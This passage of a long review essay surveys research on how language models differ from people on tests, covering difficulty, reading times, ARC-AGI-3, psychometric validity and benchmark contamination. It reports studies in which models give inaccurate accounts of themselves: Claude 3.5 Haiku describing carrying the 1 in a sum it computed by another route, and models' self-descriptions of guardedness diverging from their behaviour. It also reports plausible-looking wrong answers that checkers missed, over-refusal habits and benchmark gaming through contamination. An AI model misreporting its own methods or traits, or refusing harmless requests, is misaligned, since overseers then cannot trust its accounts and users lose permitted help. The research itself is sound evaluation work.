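Nobody seems to have repeated the whole set of tests on models from 2025 or 2026, but narrower results are consistent with the original findings. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper about writing better prompts automatically, reports that its prompts helped most on the less common shifts. They also helped weaker reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting, so those models had not mastered the cipher either.

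*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with nested clauses, like the one in its title, that describe either plausible or implausible events. On hard questions about very deeply nested sentences, Claude without extended thinking got 18% right for plausible sentences and 16% for implausible ones. With thinking, it got 59% and 61%. On easy questions, thinking helped Claude much more with the implausible sentences, so it relied less on what usually happens. But thinking helped Gemini and DeepSeek more with the plausible ones, so training for reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from relying on what is familiar.

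### Do models fail where people find things hard?

If models made mistakes only on questions that people find hard, users could trust them with easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the BigScience research project's BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. Each had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on a study in which participants estimated what percentage of ordinary people would get it wrong. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling one seven-letter word scores 50. The researchers put every question in 15 wordings and classified the answers as correct, wrong or avoidant (the model refused or didn't really answer).

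Models got worse as questions got harder for people. The correlation was high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But the models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, even the lowest. The one exception was easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was nearly perfect. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level of any benchmark. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

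Zhou and colleagues explain the harm with addition. Nobody used early models as calculators, because they failed all the time. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so users began to trust them. But a model might then fail on "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed on "3913 + 92 =". Larger models with more training on human feedback also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. On difficult questions, people checking the answers often missed the errors.

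These difficulty scores measure how hard people expect a task to be, which may differ from how well they do on it. Expected difficulty is still the right measure here, because users decide which tasks to give a model based on how hard the tasks look to them.

The models in the study date from 2020 to 2023. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose the examples by hand, so these show that such failures continued but not how common they were.

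Broader comparisons of difficulty for people and for models have had mixed results. *RIDE* (2025) finds that a group of models tended to have lower average accuracy on mathematics problems that people rated as harder, with a correlation of −0.52 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no agreement between human and model difficulty on most of its datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the two were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

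Part of this disagreement probably comes from the range of questions. Zhou and colleagues' sums run from one digit to a hundred, and everyone finds a hundred-digit sum harder. Among exam questions at roughly the same level, small differences decide the ranking, and the human measures are cruder, such as question length. So human difficulty may predict fairly well whether a model will struggle with a whole class of tasks, but only poorly which questions in that class it will get wrong.

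More reasoning may further weaken the link between how hard a problem is for people and how hard it is for a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC mathematics contests, for which students' results give a measure of difficulty. They trained a probe, a simple statistical predictor, to estimate the model's chance of success from its internal activity before it began to answer. As the effort rose from low to high, the correlation between the probe's estimate of difficulty and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

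This fits the idea that models become less like people as they solve more of what people find hard. But the probe's estimates also became less accurate at high effort, with their correlation with the model's actual success rate falling from 0.58 to 0.40. Added noise would also weaken their correlation with human difficulty, so it may explain some of the drop in that correlation.

Evaluators also can't rely on a model to tell them what people will find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's rankings of questions by difficulty had a correlation of 0.34 with how hard the questions were for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' rankings were closer to one another than to the students' results.

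People share some of the odd failures seen in models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave the same everyday reasoning problems to people and to models. Changing a single word could raise or lower accuracy in both groups. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt, Google's small gemma-4-12b matched individual participants as closely as the participants matched one another. If the study had tested only models, these failures would have looked specific to machines.

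### Better prediction, worse likeness to readers

Psychologists can use reading times to compare people and models word by word. People slow down at words they didn't expect. A word's surprisal measures how unexpected it is, and is the same quantity as a model's loss on that word. Psychologists test how well surprisal explains the time readers spend on each word.

According to Oh and Linzen, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better until about 2022, when the relationship reversed. For example, many people reading "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" don't know this fact and slow down at the last word. A model that has learned it gives "Tupelo" a high probability and so predicts no delay.

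One cause of the differences is long-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, which is 150,000 times as many. A model can also memorise some passages after a few exposures. As evidence, Oh and Linzen cite an analysis in which models predicted names much better than readers did, and the gap was widest for the largest models. Models trained on less text fit human reading times better, although limiting the text also changes other things.

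The second cause is short-term memory. A model has access to every earlier word in a long text, and its record of them doesn't fade. When a passage is repeated, a model can become almost certain of each word, but people don't read it nearly as much faster as that certainty would predict. People also struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", because by the time they reach "ate" they have lost track of who did the eating. This slows them down more than models' probabilities predict. Models don't necessarily understand such sentences, though, and Claude scores low on nested sentences when it answers without thinking first.

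The gap between models and people is even wider for rereading. The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes an eye-tracking study, which the agency funded, of sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Models predicted fairly well how long people paused when they kept reading forwards, but not how often they went back. In the misleading sentences, people were about 92% more likely to look back from the key word, but no model predicted an increase of more than 8%. People spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, while the models predicted at most 29.

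These findings are about whether models can stand in for human readers. A developer who asks one model to check whether another model's instructions are clear to people may get the wrong answer, because the model won't be confused by the sentences that confuse people. Someone using a model to summarise a report doesn't need it to share that confusion.

### Tests in invented languages

Researchers can use invented languages to test whether a model follows rules or repeats familiar text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages to models in plain English and gave no example of the output. Critics use "stochastic parrot" to mean a model that strings words together by their statistics without regard to meaning. The researchers wanted to test the strong version of this claim, that models only reproduce surface patterns. They used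 GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model that had only been pre-trained, and Qwen with and without thinking, collecting 50 outputs for each rule.

In one test, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an ordinary English story, a median of about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its output were from the list. When they asked for a story in a language built from those pairs, the median was 57%. If the model were only echoing the prompt, the two figures should have been similar. Llama was the exception and showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

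In another test, models had to add a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" beside each main verb. When the instructions also said that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model's verb pairs became less similar, even though neighbouring words are usually related.

The hardest test was translation between two invented systems. In the first, "-qw" marked the past tense and "-jx" the present. In the second, "-jx" marked the past and "-qw" the future, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. There were about 15 such constraints. Every model's answers were closer to the right answer than random strings were, and Qwen with thinking sometimes got it exactly right. Another version had about 17 constraints and replaced letters with numbers and punctuation. Median similarity to the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for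 GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

The results are good evidence against the strong parrot claim, at least for the better models. They also fit the cipher experiments, because performance dropped when the right output no longer looked like ordinary text. Most models did worse at writing a story in rare letter pairs than at the double verbs, even though the story takes one main instruction and the verbs take two or three. Zimmerman and colleagues warn that they scored the tasks in different ways, so this ranking is tentative.

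It is unclear whether people would do any better, since the results include no human comparison and a person would also find 17 simultaneous rules hard. *RELIC* (2025) gives models a made-up grammar and asks whether a string obeys it. All the models fell to near chance as grammars and strings grew longer, but that alone doesn't show that they differ from people either.

### Puzzles that people find easy

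The ARC-AGI tests target the difference between the abilities of models and people, using puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

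People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. The first version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, from a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A revision in April raised the best score to 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the original grid puzzles, so evaluators could infer almost nothing from its success on one kind of puzzle that is easy for people about how it would do on the next.

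The gap then closed quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes back its moves and manages what the model keeps in view. The model got the lower score with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the higher one with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of play.

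The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models, but 99.9% is more relevant to what Astra can do when suitably equipped. The higher score suggests that much of the remaining shortfall came from difficulty keeping track of a long game rather than working out its rules. A person who plays the games can already remember what happened over many minutes. How much of that memory a tester should supply to a model depends partly on what the tester wants to know.

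### Faster than people, and by other routes

Models also learn some things far faster than people, such as translating Kalamang, the little-spoken language that Gemini 1.5 learned from materials in its prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) traced almost all of such a model's gain to the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar, which a human student would expect to help. The model still learns quickly, partly because its short-term memory keeps the whole book available while it translates. That same memory makes models poor stand-ins for human readers.

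A model tested on a real language might already know some of it from pre-training. *Rashid* (2026) therefore disguises known languages, such as Hindi and Turkish, with a cipher that swaps each letter for another. The model couldn't undo the cipher even when told to try, and for most of the languages it wrongly guessed that the hidden text was English, so its performance on the disguised languages had to come from what it learned in the prompt.

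A model can also reach the same answer as a person by a different computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. People learn at school to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. The model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties, and the other worked out only that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1.

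An arithmetic test that marks only answers can't detect this difference, and asking the model to explain its method wouldn't have revealed it either. The tracing method gives a simplified and partial picture of the network, so it can't rule out other paths that also contribute. Still, the finding shows that a correct answer, even with a sensible explanation, isn't enough to infer that a model used a human method.

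### Will the unevenness last?

People often call models' abilities "jagged" because models are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder. People would look jagged too if the tests were designed around models' abilities. One view is that jaggedness is a lasting result of how developers make models. If so, the effects of probability will come back whenever a task is hard enough to cause mistakes, and test designers will keep finding things that people do easily and models can't. The other view is that the weak spots are gaps in immature systems. In that case, they will close as models improve, even on tasks the models weren't trained for, and new ones will become harder to find.

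There is strong evidence that models are closing gaps with people on tasks that have a definite answer to check. Accuracy on second-letter acronyms rose from 3% with GPT-4 to 99.9% with o1, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% on a standard harness in about half a year. Neither early failure turned out to be a permanent limit. The ARC-AGI-3 result is weaker evidence about tasks in general, though, because the test is famous and developers have a strong incentive to work on it.

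ARC-AGI-3 also gives the other view some support. In March 2026, when the first version of ARC-AGI was almost solved, designers could still build a test that people passed and the best models failed almost completely. The cipher results for o1 fit this view too, as do the reading studies, in which models became less like people as they improved.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model can lose its weaknesses without becoming more like a person. A model that could do everything people can would still have read 150,000 times as much as a child and would still add by estimating. It would also keep improving at things no person can do. Visible failures on short, well-defined tasks will therefore probably keep declining, but models may still differ from people in their methods and in which tasks are hard for them.

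We can't tell from high scores how much of the old pattern remains, because a model that gets everything right shows no pattern of errors. The better test is to make the task harder until the model starts to fail and see whether it fails on the unusual answers first, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1.

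## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in a model?

A model and a person can get the same score on a test for different reasons. Psychologists have a similar problem when they give one group of people a test written for another, and they have developed ways to check for it. They use the word construct for a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or extraversion. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its designers say it measures.

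### How psychologists build a test

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the process with a personality test. The designers start with a theory of how people differ, such as the Big Five, which describes personality with five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then write items, which are questions or statements whose answers should depend mainly on one trait. For one open-mindedness item, people rate how much they agree that they are inventive.

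Next, the designers give the items to a sample of the people the test is for, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They check whether answers to the items for each trait vary together, rewrite or drop the items that don't fit, and try again. They also set aside some answers to check that the chosen items didn't work only by chance. They can interpret one person's score only after this calibration.

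The calibration rests on the factor model. For item *i*, it says that

*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = α<sub>*i*</sub> + λ<sub>*i*</sub>ξ + ε<sub>*i*</sub>.

Here *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer and ξ is the test taker's level of the trait. The intercept α<sub>*i*</sub> is the average answer when ξ is zero. The loading λ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The noise ε<sub>*i*</sub> is everything else that affects the answer.

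Nobody can observe the trait ξ, so researchers work out the loadings from the correlations between items. Suppose the trait and all the answers have a variance of 1, and the noise in one item is unrelated to the noise in another. Two items then correlate only because both depend on the trait, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>. If three items all correlate at 0.36 with one another, each has a loading of 0.6. The square of the loading is the share of an item's variance that the trait explains, which here is 36%.

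These loadings describe the people in the sample. The same item may have a different loading in a group that understands a word differently or lacks the trait.

### Equal scores with different meanings

Measurement invariance is the condition that this doesn't happen. Sühr and colleagues use the definition that the psychologist William Meredith gave in 1993. A test is invariant for a group *g* if, for every level *y* of the trait,

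*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*),

where *F* is the distribution of answers. In words, test takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

Two groups can have the same mean and standard deviation of scores and still fail this condition. Suppose a set of logic puzzles is meant to measure reasoning, ξ, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both people and models. A total score follows the same kind of equation as a single item. For people, let the total be 50 + 8ξ plus noise with a standard deviation of 6. For models, let the loading be zero, because their scores depend on how closely the puzzles resemble their training text, so the total is 50 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Both groups then have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, since 8² + 6² = 10².

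Now suppose that reasoning also helps with finding mistakes in a contract, where the average score is 50 + 15ξ. If the noise follows a normal curve, a person who got 60 on the puzzles has an expected ξ of 8 × (60 − 50)/10² = 0.8 and an expected contract score of 62. For a model, the expected ξ is still 0 and the expected contract score is 50 whether it got 40, 60 or 80 on the puzzles, so its puzzle score doesn't help predict its contract score.

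Researchers usually test for invariance with confirmatory factor analysis. They estimate the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. A weaker form requires only equal loadings. If the loadings match but the intercepts don't, a higher score still goes with more of the trait within each group, but a model's score can't be compared with a person's.

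### The case against using human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that treating a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait is an "ontological error", meaning a mistake about what exists to be measured. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI.

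A personality test made for people may not measure the same trait in a model, for two reasons. First, nobody has calibrated the tests on models, so the loadings (how strongly each answer reflects a trait) may be wrong. Second, the trait itself may not carry over, because personality theory summarises how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. Anxiety, for example, may have no counterpart in a model, and models may differ from one another in ways that people don't.

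A humanlike average score is weak evidence that a test measures the same thing in a model as in people. Personality questionnaires usually include reversed items, such as "is quiet" on a scale for extraversion, which researchers score backwards. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on the regular items and 2 on the reversed ones. Its average is 3, which is close to the average for people, even though its answers didn't depend on what the items said.

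Sühr and colleagues also give an example with real data. In a sample of 470 people, the item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and less than 0.3 on each of the other traits. They also gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times. In its answers, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, about the same as its loading on neuroticism. Open-mindedness therefore explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

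This example is weaker than it looks because the 470 people differ from one another, while the 100 sets of answers came from one model and differ only because of random sampling. A model with a completely fixed personality would answer the same way every time, leaving no variance for any trait to explain. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those items out. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. They also report finding no invariance when they created variety by giving the model different personas.

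### Questionnaires about personality and attitudes

Other studies of personality tests have mostly found the same thing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites two in which factor analysis of models' answers gave arbitrary factors that didn't match those found in people. It also cites one that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. That study used random personas to create its sample, so its result may depend on which personas it used.

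Comparing many different models avoids this problem. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, empathy and well-being. They calculated one summary score per model for each questionnaire, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance between models. This first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second only 12.0%. So questionnaires meant to measure quite different traits largely separated the models along the same dimension.

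Plisiecki and colleagues think this component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models at one end agreed more with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less with statements that make the speaker look good. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with one another about some items. A score that gave most weight to those items correlated 0.86 with the component. But when three psychology students rated the items on six properties, including inner-life content and social desirability, the ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

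The 47.1% figure applies to the summary scores, not the individual answers. It comes from models alone, so it doesn't show how people would compare on the same 45 questionnaires. But it does show that a difference between two models on, say, an empathy questionnaire may have little to do with empathy.

Jung and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predict what models do. They gave 17 models established scales for sexism, racism and morality, and paired each scale with a realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to an American city. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

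None of the scales predicted the models' behaviour well, though they did fairly well on other checks. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as a sample of 150 people did, although reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. As theory predicts, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But for sexism and racism, the correlation between scores and behaviour was negative. Models with lower sexism scores, for example, tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity.

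One possible reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The study had only one task for each scale, and a correlation across 16 or 17 models is imprecise. Still, someone who used the sexism scale to choose a model for writing references might well have chosen one of the worst.

Sühr and colleagues would expect such failures from scales built for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether a questionnaire built for models does better. Its 300 items covered habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks. Contreras found five factors in the 25 models' answers using half of the data, and found them again in the other half.

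Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual responses for the same five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with these ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. People's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by AI judges, so they weren't just noise. Only wordiness showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance. So borrowing human traits is only part of the problem, because asking models to describe themselves seems to be a poor way to find out what they do even when the questions suit them.

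### Tests of ability

These results don't carry over directly to tests of ability. A model may call itself careful when it isn't, but when it solves an equation in an ability test, the doubt is about what else it can do.

For right-or-wrong questions, researchers replace the factor model with a curve. A test taker of ability θ gets a question right with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>),

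where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a*, which plays the part of the loading, is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted such curves to the answers of 1,000 open models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They wanted to know whether its single total score covers one ability or several.

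Paquin and Jain estimated two abilities for each model, one for science and mathematics and another for the remaining MMLU subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. Because this is less than 1, Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes separate abilities. That wording is stronger than the result, because models good at one are nearly always good at the other. The difference can still matter to someone choosing a model. According to Paquin and Jain, picking the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the right choices for scientific work.

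A high correlation between benchmark scores across models doesn't show that the models have a general ability like the one psychologists infer in people. Sühr and colleagues point out that the scores may rise together because some models are larger and had more training data. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies similarly rise together because both increase with age. The models in Paquin and Jain's sample ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, so size could account for much of the correlation.

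MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Sühr and colleagues note that a developer could raise a model's total score by training it further on law, and that it would be absurd to call this an increase in general intelligence. So a benchmark may not measure the same thing even across models.

Paquin and Jain compared models only with other models. To test invariance between models and people, researchers would need both to answer the same questions. It is also unclear what a fair sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them built from the same few pre-trained ones. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. Treating such near-copies as independent test takers would make the results look more certain than they are.

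### Common faults in benchmarks

Many benchmarks have simpler problems than a lack of invariance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, then used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts chose the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

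Almost every paper had a weakness. About a fifth didn't define what they were trying to measure, and nearly half of the rest used a definition that other researchers would contest. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty, so readers of the others couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

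Many designers also chose questions because they were easy to get, which causes a particular problem with exams made for people. The AIME mathematics contest doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do with larger numbers, which are harder for it. A benchmark may also require skills it isn't supposed to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, and a model that reasons correctly can lose marks for getting the format wrong.

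When two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Its exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the faults are common enough that this hardly affects the conclusion.

### When the test is in the training data

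Data contamination, the problem behind GPT-4's Codeforces results, occurs when a model has seen the test questions or close variants in training and may remember the answers. Exams made for people are especially prone to it because past papers and worked solutions are often online.

Contamination can give models of very different ability the same score. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to 80% of them, independently of which ones it can solve. It scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A model that can solve 90% of the questions and has memorised none of the answers gets the same score. On a new test of the same kind, the first model would drop to 50% and the second would stay at 90%. In the factor model, memorising raises the intercept and lowers the loading.

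Bean and colleagues describe less obvious ways a test score can overstate a model's ability. The model may have seen part of an answer or a closely related problem. Even developers who aren't trying to cheat may keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, until their models are better at the benchmark than at the ability it is meant to measure.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of the better-designed benchmarks. Yet models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because contamination (test problems appearing in the training data) had raised their original scores. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some questions private or generating new ones. They can also put a unique marker in the test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data.

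### When a low score hides a competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn that researchers can also read too much into a bad score. They distinguish performance from competence, a term from linguistics and psychology for a system's capacity to do well under ideal conditions. Competence is close to what evaluators call capability. A student's performance can exceed their competence if they cheat, or fall short of it if they are anxious. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers readily explain away models' successes but too often take their failures as showing a lack of competence.

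They call one form of this bias *auxiliary oversight*, which means ignoring obstacles unrelated to the competence being tested. One such obstacle is an extra demand in the task. To find out whether a model knows grammar, a researcher could ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or could check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gave better results, because the model didn't have to judge grammar in words.

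Extra demands can also make a comparison with people unfair. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds, with no further training in between. Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another.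 Researchers found that a small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method.

Researchers risk explaining away every failure like this. Models can solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but they do worse when the researcher shuffles the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools. Researchers can test this explanation by giving models help with counting. If counting is the only obstacle, the models should then solve the shuffled puzzles. The explanation matters less to a user who needs the whole task done, because a model that can't count will fail whichever explanation is right.

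The other form of bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, denying that a model is competent because its method isn't the human one. For example, someone might deny that Claude 3.5 Haiku can really add because it uses two paths instead of carrying the 1. Millière and Rathkopf would instead ask whether the method works for sums the model hasn't seen, which would rule out a table of memorised sums but not an unfamiliar general method.

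This is compatible with most of what Sühr and colleagues say. A model can have a real ability and still score too high or too low on a human test of it.

### Is it enough for a score to predict?

One reply is that a score can be useful without measuring a human trait, as long as it predicts what a model will do. A bank doesn't need a theory of character to use a credit score. If models that do well on an exam also do well at office work, an employer can use the exam to choose a model without knowing why it works.

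Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what must be true for such predictions to work. To predict how a model will do on new questions of the same kind, the test questions must be independent of the model, a fair sample and numerous enough. Contamination violates the first condition. To predict results on other benchmarks, we also need evidence that scores stay stable when the data and the scoring change. To draw conclusions about a whole kind of work, we need reasons to think the benchmark covers the essential parts of that work.

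ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs label photographs. When researchers built a new version by following the original procedure, programs did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. So the original scores could be used to tell which program was better, but they overstated how often it would label new photographs correctly.

Based on results like this, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks drive progress because they rank models reliably. This is the one opposing view that Sühr and colleagues answer at length. They agree, but say the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models learn from very different material, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on another.

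The reply is therefore right when somebody has checked the prediction on similar models and similar work. The sexism scale shows what can happen when nobody checks. The reply also gives little help with a task that nobody has tried yet, which is often where a developer most needs a prediction. For a new task, we need some reason to expect an old pattern to continue, and that usually means having a theory of what the score measures.

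In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for building such theories with a method that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. A nomological network is a set of expected relations between traits, and between traits and things we can observe. On this view, "reasoning" means whatever has a particular set of relations to the rest of the network. A good test of reasoning should correlate strongly with tests of related abilities and weakly with tests of unrelated ones.

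Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Sühr and colleagues adopt this definition, but Freiesleben thinks it is too demanding for models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms only for narrow abilities such as addition. Sühr and colleagues are more hopeful, because researchers can alter a model's training or internal workings and see whether its scores change as predicted. Under the other account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers judge whether there is enough evidence for each use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means.

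To measure reasoning, Freiesleben would start from a standard theory of human abilities. The theory divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and predicts that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. Evaluators would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether the score correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. This approach keeps "reasoning" close to its usual meaning, although the relationships between abilities may turn out to be different in models.

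Some studies that Freiesleben cites suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If so, either the tests are bad or the theory of human abilities doesn't fit models, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have less experience than psychologists. But evaluators who always blame the benchmark could never discover that models' abilities are structured differently from people's.

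Jung and colleagues found that the sexism and racism scales correlated as theory predicted but still failed to predict behaviour. A network made only of links between tests can look sound even if all the tests share the same fault, so it also has to include what models do outside the tests. Freiesleben requires this when someone uses a score to choose a model for real work.

Sühr and colleagues add that a successful prediction is better evidence for a theory when it would probably have failed if the theory were wrong. Larger models do better on most tests, so finding that they do better at both reasoning and memory only weakly supports a theory of reasoning. The support would be stronger if, of two models with the same size and amount of training, the one with the higher reasoning score also did better at planning tasks unlike any in the test.

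## How well do known scores predict performance on new tasks?

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average does not predict whether the model will solve a particular question, even a very easy or very hard one. The average also poorly predicts the model's scores on other mathematics benchmarks.

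Researchers have developed better ways to predict a model's results from its existing scores. These methods work fairly well for benchmarks that resemble old ones and less well for unfamiliar ones. There is very little evidence about how well they predict performance on kinds of work that no benchmark covers.

### One score for many benchmarks

A single benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale. They give each model *m* a capability *C*<sub>*m*</sub> and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*<sub>*b*</sub>, and assume that

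score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)),

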